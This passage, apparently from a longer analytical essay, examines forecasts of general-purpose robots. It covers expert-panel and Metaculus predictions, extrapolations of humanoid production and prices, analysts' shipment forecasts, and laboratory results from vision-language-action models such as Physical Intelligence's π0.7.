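That is a saving of 39%. A robot with the success rate of Figure's home trials could match the experts' average on a chore like this, although few people would be happy to pay for it. The experts may be roughly right about the hours saved, but people who read only the headline could still get the wrong idea of how well the robots work.

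### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to question the same people every month. One-off surveys record opinions only once, often from people with no stake in being right. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists and economists, and 60 superforecasters, who earned that title in earlier geopolitical tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that members of the public also answer the questions. The monthly rounds, or waves, have covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research.

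Some of LEAP's best-known results came from three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the wording because even in the slow scenario, AI could do fairly standard tasks that people now do in homes and factories. No scenario matched the view of someone who, like Brooks, expected robots to remain clumsy until 2036. A panellist with that view would presumably pick "slow" and so appear to expect working household robots.

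Critics found a separate mistake in how the institute reported the answers. The panellists had estimated what share of LEAP members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The median expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% probability that rapid progress would occur. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later revised both the report and the post.

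The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, 95% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15% will call events rapid anyway because people disagree about what they have seen. The share the expert should expect to choose "rapid" is:

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

An answer of 23% could mean a probability of 10%, or of 23% if the whole panel would always agree, and nobody can recover the underlying probability from the answer alone. Letting a panel decide the outcome is a reasonable way to handle events that are hard to define exactly, such as robots that "do most household tasks", but the forecast is then partly a prediction of how the panel will judge.

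LEAP uses the same method to date artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists estimated the probability that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

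The definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so these are not forecasts about robots. A system could meet it in full without any physical ability. The comparison with the AI Impacts series is therefore rather strange, because LEAP's experts put the easier event, without physical work, in 2050, while machine-learning researchers put the harder one, with every physical task included, in 2042. The real gap is wider, since LEAP's 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we include that chance and interpolate between the published quartiles, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. Who is asked and how the question is worded evidently matter more here than whether the question includes robots.

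### Metaculus and the model Ferrari

Anyone can submit predictions to the forecasting site Metaculus, which combines them into a continuously updated forecast. Its questions come with resolution criteria, which company heads rarely give when they predict a date.

The most popular Metaculus question involving a robot is when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. About 1,900 people had forecast it by July 2026. The median forecast moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a slightly later date, October 2032.

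To count, a single system must hold a long conversation without being recognised as a machine, answer exam questions across many subjects, write programs, and assemble a detailed scale model of a 1970s Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. The model car is the only physical test. It tests dexterity quite well, since the parts are small and the steps are many, but it takes place at a table, with whatever robotic hardware suits the job. The robot doesn't have to work at a human pace, succeed nine times out of ten or be for sale, so a forecast of 2032 is for a laboratory demonstration.

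Another Metaculus question concerns a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn from video. The forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The odds therefore rose from 0.82 to 2.85, as if the forecasters had seen evidence three and a half times as likely in a world where the robot arrives as in one where it doesn't. The price condition was already easy to meet, since Unitree began offering a small humanoid for about $6,000 in 2025, so most of the remaining doubt must be about the learning.

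A robot that learns from video needn't be useful in a home. It could watch a film of someone folding a shirt and copy the movements badly, or copy them well but sell only to universities. The rise to 74% is decent evidence that informed people expect cheap, trainable robots soon, but it would be a mistake to use it as a probability for general-purpose robots. The mistake is tempting because the robot in the question sounds so much like the one people want.

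### Do experts underestimate robots as they underestimated AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's scores on standard tests. In LEAP's fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the results were published. An earlier paper from the institute found that both groups had also underestimated scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

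In the eighth wave, too, progress nearly overtook the forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

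The evidence is mixed. A reader of the LiveCodeBench post pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15 and that earlier models had already solved three between them. In a public survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those forecasters were an unusual group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

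Epoch AI says that last forecast seems to include robotics, whereas the AI Futures Project describes it as covering only cognitive tasks. The people answering the question probably disagreed about this too. Even if they did agree, their accuracy on benchmarks is no reason to trust them on robots, because people who expect everything to happen quickly will look accurate about whatever does.

The 2016 survey gives rough evidence against moving expert dates for robots earlier just because AI, which now controls robots, has advanced faster than experts expected. The same group gave early 2022 for folding laundry and 2050 for matching the best students in the Putnam, a famously hard mathematics competition. Laundry folding is now more than four years overdue. In December 2025, however, the start-up Axiom reported that its program had solved all 12 problems in that year's Putnam, more than 24 years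 ahead of the forecast, though some took it longer than the students are allowed. Moving all the 2016 dates earlier would have improved the Putnam forecast but made the laundry forecast worse.

The Putnam is an extreme case, and not every software milestone came early. The respondents expected machines to beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds within three years, which seems to have been too soon. Still, they expected robots to handle laundry decades before machines could do Putnam mathematics, and the mathematics came first. Moravec had pointed out nearly thirty years earlier that physical skills are harder to automate than abstract reasoning.

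The street race is a better reason to expect some carry-over, because it is a physical milestone that came early. But running is more like a benchmark than folding is. A clock gives the score, and one good run by one robot is enough to set a record. Engineers can also let a simulated robot fall over millions of times at almost no cost, and the road behaves much the same in the simulation as in Beijing. Cloth is difficult to simulate, every pile is different, and a household cares about the ordinary attempt, not the best one. Solving five problems in 15 is enough for a model to beat the experts' forecast for 2026, but a household whose robot folded shirts at that rate would still have to fold ten of every 15 itself.

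This explanation fits the survey's three physical milestones, but it is easy to find a pattern in so few cases. If it is right, expert forecasts are most likely to be too late for tasks that a machine can practise easily and needs to complete only once, such as assembling the Metaculus Ferrari. The benchmark results are little reason to expect an earlier date for a robot that clears the table every evening in an unfamiliar kitchen.

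## Extrapolating robot production and prices

Survey answers about robots change with the wording of the question. Production and price figures look firmer because they come from counts of machines or sales totals, and a forecaster can extend them without asking for anyone's opinion. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimated the output and recent growth of five kinds of robot.

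The last column of the table projects the number of humanoids in 2031 at each growth rate. It multiplies the 2025 figure of 16,000 by 2^(72/d), where d is the doubling time in months and 72 is the number of months from 2025 to 2031.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Humanoids built in 2031 at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 65 million |
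| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.4 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 73,000 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 53,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 27,000 |

The highest figure is about 2,500 times the lowest, although every row starts from the same 16,000 machines.

Denain and Rivière's extrapolation of the humanoid trend reaches about 75 million robots in 2031, apparently counting all those in existence and not just that year's output. They call this projection speculative. The series contains only three yearly changes, too few for a sensible error bar, and doubling output is much easier from a few hundred machines than from 500,000. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so the trend is a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work. Still, they give the projection some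 weight, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage and makers have not yet invested much in automated production lines.

They trust the quadruped trend more because companies buy those robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Using it instead of the humanoid trend cuts the 2031 figure by 96%. But growth rates also change within a class. Robotic arms had a long plateau before Chinese factories set off new growth in the 2010s, and sales of robotic lawnmowers are growing by more than 300% a year within the slow-growing wheeled category.

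New products often grow quickly at first and more slowly later, so the rows of the table may describe successive stages of growth better than alternative scenarios. If humanoid output doubled every 6 months for two years, every 10 months for the next two and every 33 months for the two after that, it would reach about 2.2 million robots in 2031. A forecaster would then need to know when growth will slow, and couldn't learn that from a trend fitted before the slowdown.

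### If demand suddenly jumps

A smooth trend also leaves out the possibility that robots will suddenly become able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière assume that this happens and ask how fast factories could respond. They forecast deployment at scale, but don't try to predict when robots will gain the ability it depends on.

Most of their precedents come from wars. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand rose, and the last column divides the second factor by the first.

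| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

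Denain and Rivière use acceleration factors of 1.4 to 2.2, taken from the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude the largest and smallest accelerations. Quadruped output now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives annual growth factors of 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling time of roughly 5 to 7 months. Including all six cases would widen the range of doubling times to between 3.5 and 8 months.

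For humanoids, they imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime growth would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year. This estimate could be too high, because governments could order car factories to build tanks and no robot company has that power. It could also be too low, because a machine that replaced much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any of these wartime programmes.

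### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière checked this range against the factories and parts that manufacturers would need. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

To estimate the floor space, they used Agility Robotics' factory, which makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. Agility is aiming for 10,000 a year, and they assumed it would manage 60% of that, or 6,000. At that rate, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The assumption is generous, since Agility now makes at most a twelfth as many. But it isn't absurd, because it implies about the same output per square foot as a car factory.

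The tightest limit they found is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. In the fairly basic design that Denain and Rivière costed, six are of a type called planetary, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Robot makers could reach even that number only by taking every planetary reducer from its current users. If robot output kept doubling every six months, they would hit this limit about two and a half years after 2025.

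The basic design also has simple hands. Each hand of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (the units that drive its movements), and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If robots needed three times as many reducers of every type, the ceiling would drop to about 170,000 robots a year. The ceiling could therefore be lowest for the dexterous robots that general-purpose work seems to require, unless better software makes simple grippers good enough. Denain and Rivière think software has often made up for weak hardware.

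Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow at least fourfold by 2030, or 10- to 30-fold if demand jumps. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories, they conclude that makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think that more than 15 million would take unusually good luck.

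Those numbers are based on the assumption that demand will be enormous from the end of 2027. Extending the present trend without any such jump gives 16 million humanoids in 2030, which is more than Denain and Rivière think the industry could plausibly build with almost unlimited money. In this case, inside-view details about gearboxes and factories reveal a weakness in the trend that forecasters would miss if they looked only at production figures.

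### The longer record of industrial and service robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, has compiled robot statistics for three decades. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that the number in operation has more than doubled in seven years. The federation expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year, a rate that would double annual installations in roughly ten years.

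Nearly all the recent growth happened in China, where installations rose 20% to 354,000. Installations fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Subtracting China from the world totals leaves about 247,000 installations in 2024 and 246,000 in 2025, so installations in the rest of the world barely changed. A global growth rate can therefore depend heavily on one country's industrial expansion.

Sales of service robots, which work outside manufacturing, are growing faster. Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts 2025 sales at almost 250,000 robots for professional use, nearly half of which move goods, and 34.2 million for consumers, up 37%. The federation's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) reported professional growth of only 9% for 2024, but the rise from 9% to 24% may not mean that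 the market is accelerating. The federation bases these totals on a sample of suppliers that changes every year, and it strongly discourages comparing one report with another.

In 2026 the federation counted humanoids for the first time. It found that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) for commercial and professional use in 2025, or about one for every 85 industrial robots installed.

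### How many humanoids are there?

Other organisations report higher numbers. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Its competitor IDC reports about 18,000, six times as many as in 2024 (CGTN, 2026). Interact Analysis, another research firm, estimates that makers built more than 20,000 (Wiley Industry News, 2026, *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly*).

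Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ just as much. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) puts worldwide humanoid shipments at just over 22,000, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry committee claims more than 40,000 from China alone (*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, Global Times, 2026).

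Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting machines on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The federation accepts wheels but leaves out small robots. These differences affect estimates of this year's market much more than a six-year projection. If output doubles every six months, a threefold disagreement about the starting point shifts the forecast date by less than ten months.

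The newest figures suggest growth is slowing. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 since January, again from Counterpoint. The firm's published growth rates imply that shipments roughly doubled twice in a row, from about 5,500 in the first half of 2025 to 10,500 in the second half and 22,000 in the first half of 2026. For shipments to double again in the second half of 2026, makers would have to ship about 28,000 in the fourth quarter. If they only match the third quarter, the half-year total will be about 32,000, up 45% from the first half.

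One slower half-year may be temporary, but even a small change in the growth rate greatly changes the projection for 2031. Counterpoint forecasts 210% growth for the whole of 2026, to more than 50,000 units, which corresponds to a doubling time of a little over seven months. Six years of growth at that rate would give 14 million humanoids a year in 2031 instead of 65 million.

### Who buys them

Counterpoint found that entertainment accounted for 33.6% of shipments in the first half of 2026, research and data production for 27%, guiding visitors and similar services for 19%, manufacturing for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%. Factories and warehouses together received just under 18%, or about 3,900 machines.

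WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports an estimate by a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, that more than 70% of shipments were for industrial and commercial use. This may be consistent with Counterpoint's breakdown, though it seems to contradict it. Everything in that breakdown except research and data production adds up to 70.3%, so Smart Analytics Global may count stage shows and visitor guides as commercial.

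A robot in a factory may not be doing much useful work. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says that humanoid projects in manufacturing and warehouses are still proofs of concept. Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 were put to real-world use, mostly in small trials. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) that carmakers are testing single-digit or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. She also says that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data for AI models.

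Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot's fleet at the Chimelong theme parks should reach about 1,000 robots by the end of the year. These robots are doing paid work, but entertaining and guiding visitors takes much less dexterity than housework. Galbot's robots in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan have moved from a trial to daily operation, which is better evidence of usefulness, though a pharmacy is much more orderly than a family kitchen.

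Purchases for data collection are especially weak evidence. Companies buy these robots to record movements that later robots can learn from, so the orders depend on the buyers' belief that useful robots are coming. Sales could grow quickly for several years on that belief alone, then collapse if the robots did not improve.

### What a falling price measures

The fall in Unitree's average humanoid price, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, works out at 47% a year:

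√(166,400 / 593,400) = 0.53

Six more years at that rate would bring the average price to about 3,700 yuan in 2031, or a little over $500. That seems too little to cover the cost of building a human-sized machine with dozens of motors and gearboxes.

A shift towards smaller models could explain the whole fall in the average price without any price cut. For example, if Unitree had always charged 600,000 yuan for a large humanoid and 100,000 for a small one, a drop in the large model's share of sales from 99% to 13% would have lowered the average from 595,000 to 165,000 yuan, almost exactly the recorded fall. The real decline probably combines cheaper robots with a shift to smaller ones. Counterpoint reports strong demand for small humanoids and names Unitree's G1, the company's main seller, as one of the leading models.

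Comparing the prices of similar machines gives a slower decline. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that one of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s. An equivalent from a large Chinese maker now costs about $50,000. A twentyfold fall over twenty years is about 14% a year. At that rate, Unitree's average price would be about 68,000 yuan in 2031, 18 times the other projection. This is a single example, and prices have probably fallen faster recently.

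AgiBot's revenue per robot doesn't show a steep fall either. Its revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and nearly 2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Dividing these figures by Omdia's estimate of 5,168 humanoids for 2025 and Counterpoint's 9,700 for the first half of 2026 gives about 203,000 and 206,000 yuan per robot. These are not true prices, because revenue can include services and other products, but they suggest that Unitree's 47% is a poor estimate for the whole industry.

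None of these figures is the price of a fixed ability, such as clearing a kitchen without help. Cheaper hardware would also lower only part of a customer's bill. McKinsey's Ani Kelkar estimated that the robot accounts for $20 of every $100 spent on deployment, in which case halving its price would save the customer 10%.

### How analysts' forecasts have done

Analysts have mostly underestimated humanoid sales. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) forecast 1,000 shipments in 2025, but Omdia and IDC counted 13 to 18 times as many. In April 2025 Interact Analysis predicted just over 40,000 in 2032, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots*. Counterpoint found that makers came within about 2,000 of that figure in the first nine months of 2026, so they will almost certainly pass it six years early.

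Forecasts made much closer to the event did little better. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley predicted that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year, and it has since raised the figure to 28,000 and then 50,000, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* (2026). Global Times cites a count of 14,400 for China in 2025, so the bank's first forecast implied no growth, unless it was using a narrower definition. In April, TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that output would at most roughly double, which would be about 28,000 starting from the same 14,400. The five largest makers, all Chinese, passed that figure in the first nine months, when they shipped about 32,000.

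Bank of America erred in the other direction. It forecast 90,000 shipments worldwide for 2026, which would now require 52,000 in the fourth quarter.

The simple trend was fairly accurate over the same year. Doubling every six months from 16,000 in 2025 gives 64,000 in 2026. Shipments will reach about 54,000 if the fourth quarter matches the third, which would make the trend about 20% too high, a smaller error than TrendForce's or Bank of America's. However, one year is a very short test, and the same trend becomes implausible by 2030.

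Interact expected humanoid sales to be slow because of poor dexterity, short battery life, high prices and missing safety standards. Most of those obstacles remain, and few humanoids do ordinary work, but sales exceeded the forecast because entertainers, researchers and data collectors bought them. Interact seems to have judged the robots' usefulness largely correctly but underestimated how many people would buy them. Someone who judged the forecast only by units shipped would conclude that Interact had underestimated the technology.

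The firm has since raised its forecast to more than 700,000 shipments in 2035, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Marco Wang, an analyst at the firm, says this covers only real-world applications, which makes it a better forecast to test than the old one. If about 2,000 of the humanoids built in 2025 qualified, shipments would have to grow by about 80% a year for ten years to reach 700,000.

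Other analysts also expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, Smart Analytics Global predicts about half a million, and Bank of America predicts 1.2 million. Growth from 50,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 would mean shipments doubling about every 14 months, twice as long as this year's doubling time. These forecasts are far below the 16 million from the simple trend, and well within what Denain and Rivière think factories could build. However, they don't separate robots by what they do, such as dancing in a theme park or unloading a dishwasher. Interact's newer forecast comes closer to addressing usefulness, and Wang says rapid growth after 2032 will depend on robots working reliably without human help, customers earning an acceptable return, and clearer regulation.

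## Laboratory results and the dispute over scaling

To extrapolate robots' abilities and not just their sales, a forecaster needs the same test repeated on successive robots over several years. Robotics has hardly any such tests. It has a growing number of laboratory results, mostly from the companies that built the robots.

Roboticists disagree about how to read those results. One camp believes that robots will keep improving through scaling, as language models did. Scaling means training larger neural networks on larger and more varied datasets. Sceptics mostly accept the results but think robots lack something that more of the same data won't supply.

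### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the recent results come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence, describes one of the most capable of these models in detail.

Training begins with a model that already connects pictures and words. π0.7 starts from a version of Google's Gemma with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so it can recognise a fridge before it is trained to move a robot arm. Engineers then train it on recordings of robot arms that people steer by teleoperation. These recordings include the camera images, the joint positions and the commands sent to the motors. π0.7 also learns from failed attempts, earlier models' attempts, and videos that people filmed while using their own hands.

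From these recordings the network learns to predict what the robot did next. Training adjusts the model π to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

log π(a | o, C)

Here o stands for the recent camera images and joint positions, C for the instruction and other context, and a for the next 50 movement commands, which cover about one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The quantity is large when the model gives the recorded movement a high probability.

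Recordings often show operators doing the same task in different ways. If one operator grasps a cup from the left and another from the right, the average of the two movements may miss the handle. π0.7 therefore has a separate part that starts from random numbers and refines them into a single movement in five steps. Annotators also score recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and mark any mistakes. The model can then learn from sloppy work without copying it, because engineers always request quality 5 and no mistakes when they run it.

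When someone asks the robot to clean a kitchen, a planning model chooses a step, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator can then generate what the cameras should show a few seconds later if the step goes well. π0.7 combines the instruction, the generated image and up to four camera views, and produces 50 commands. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, which usually takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and then π0.7 produces new commands from the latest camera images, so the robot can start to correct a slipped grasp almost at once.

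Each drawing takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors. A laboratory can afford that, but it would add a lot to the cost of running a $20,000 household robot.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, was mainly a test of whether a robot could work in unfamiliar homes. The company trained the model on data from about 104 homes and had it tidy bedrooms and kitchens in others. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works*, their task-by-task review of the evidence, that π0.5 performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, though the robot often failed on its first try.

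Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, was designed to be more reliable at familiar tasks. It practised by reinforcement learning, learning from its own successes and failures as well as from human examples. The company said that this more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest tasks, and that one robot made espresso for 13 hours. In April 2026, π0.7, a single general model, matched the specialised π*0.6 models.

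Ai and colleagues say that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them, the rate falls to between 60% and 80%.

One experiment used a pair of UR5e arms, heavy industrial machines that the company had never used to collect laundry data. π0.7 folded a T-shirt, laid flat on a table, in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, made three attempts each by remote control and succeeded in 80.6%. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the count was presumably slightly different.)

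The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. With 30 attempts, chance could easily move the human figure by 14 percentage points in either direction, and the text doesn't give the model's number of attempts. The operators also had no opportunity to practise. But the model adapted its technique, grasping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller arms had usually tilted the gripper.

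For longer unfamiliar jobs, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person had to coach the robot one instruction at a time instead of just naming the task. The researchers then trained a planning model on the coach's instructions. With the model in place of the coach, the robot did roughly as well on the five tasks they tried. According to BusinessGhana, Shi, one of the researchers, said that half an hour spent improving the wording of the instructions raised the success rate of an early air-fryer experiment from 5% to 95%.

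It is also unclear how new the air fryer task was to the robot, a question The Decoder raised too. The company's robot data contained no example of the task, but similar appliances appeared in the human videos and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain which tasks are unseen in such a large collection, and they argue that a new combination of old skills is just as useful to the owner. Whether the task was new still matters for forecasting, because a robot that needs something similar in its training data will learn the rarest household situations last.

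Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. Given a few thousand extra demonstrations per task, Gemini Robotics succeeded in 79% of attempts on average across six long tasks, including every attempt at packing a lunch box. With at most 100 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in more than 70% of attempts at seven of eight shorter tasks.

The table puts some of these figures beside others from the companies. Rivière and Denain collected those for napkins, T-shirts and jeans.

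| Test | What was new | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA Robotics, more than 850 napkins in 24 hours | Nothing | 99.4% |
| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | At most the garment | 95% |
| Physical Intelligence, harder clothes such as jeans | At most the garment | 75% |
| π0.7, T-shirts with UR5e arms | The robot | 80% |
| Figure, whole chores in 30 homes | The home | 56% |

Novelty lowers the rate, but so does difficulty. Jeans gave more trouble than a T-shirt on an unfamiliar robot.

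### Does more data bring predictable gains?

Scaling helps forecasters only if the gains follow a rule. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for one in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, on tasks such as pouring water. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. For two of the tasks, four people could collect enough data in one afternoon for the robots to succeed about 90% of the time in unfamiliar settings.

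Even under a power law, high reliability can take a very large amount of training data. Suppose that a robot trained in 32 homes fails 10% of the time, and that its failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of homes (an invented rate). Cutting failures to 1% would take 3,200 homes, and cutting them to 0.1% would take 320,000. The Tsinghua team trained a separate model for each task, so its power law for new kitchens doesn't extend to new chores.

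Ai and colleagues tested the effect of task variety by training one model without the most diverse fifth of their data and another without a random fifth. The model without the diverse data did much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks. In another experiment, they trained eight models on growing shares of their laundry recordings, adding the best recordings first. With quality labels, the models kept improving even as the average quality of the recordings fell, but without labels, more data sometimes made them worse.

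These experiments support the scaling camp's main premise, but they covered only four sizes of one laundry dataset, which is not enough to establish a law. Generalist AI, another start-up, claimed a power law in November 2025 from 270,000 hours of data on handling objects. But its curve measures error in predicting the next movement, and nobody knows how many more chores a robot would finish if that error fell by a given amount.

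The Toyota Research Institute ran one of the most careful comparisons of broadly trained models with single-task specialists, using 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that a model with broad prior training matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. This is good evidence that broad training helps, but not that it will keep helping at the same rate.

### Results from outside the companies

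Robot makers choose their own tests, so independent results deserve extra weight, and they are usually lower than the makers' own. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in more than 300 trials they designed. On average, it got 42% of the way through a task.

RoboChallenge, run by the Chinese robotics company Dexmal with the AI platform Hugging Face, tests models on 30 table-top tasks, with ten attempts at each. Entrants can train their models on demonstrations of every task. π0.5 completed 43% of its attempts in autumn 2025, and by January 2026 a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI had reached 50%. The difference is a little under two standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, which simulates 50 household jobs, the winning team of December 2025 scored 26%, a score that includes credit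 for partly finished jobs. All these results predate π0.7, and the best current models would probably do better.

Ai and colleagues ran π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 on the same tasks, which is the nearest thing to a repeated test of one company's models. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to all three models, π0.7 followed instructions much better than the older two. But when the task was putting a bag in a backpack with a robot that hadn't done it before, π0.5 performed very poorly and π0.6 was already good. Success rates can jump from poor to good in one generation and then have little room to rise, which makes them hard to extrapolate.

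Assessments of what robots can't do also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found no demonstration of a robot removing a rubbish bag from an indoor bin. Two months later π0.7 was removing the bag and fitting a new one, although its task didn't include tying the old bag or carrying it outside.

In robots, general language models have so far mostly done the planning, while other networks move the arms. Rivière and Denain describe Figure's robots using OpenAI's models to understand a job and track progress, and they expect this role to grow. In October 2025, Andon Labs tested planning by having language models control a robot vacuum that had to make deliveries in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people. Language models have improved a great deal since, so planning may well stop being a major obstacle before grasping does.

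### Holson's list

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had worked on Alphabet's Everyday Robots project, published a "Humanoid Olympics" of everyday tasks in five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal. He tried to choose tasks that robots could not do with current methods, which made the list a rare direct test of sceptical judgement. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he thought home robots were 15 years away.

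Holson gave physical reasons for his choices. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he opens a dog-waste bag by sliding the plastic between his fingertips, and that he wasn't sure most robot hands could make that motion. Peeling an orange takes strong, precise fingertips.

Physical Intelligence published its attempt, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), less than four months later, on 22 December. It claimed gold in three events, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. The company adapted π0.6 to each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. It considered the gold tasks in the two silver events physically impossible for its robot, whose gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

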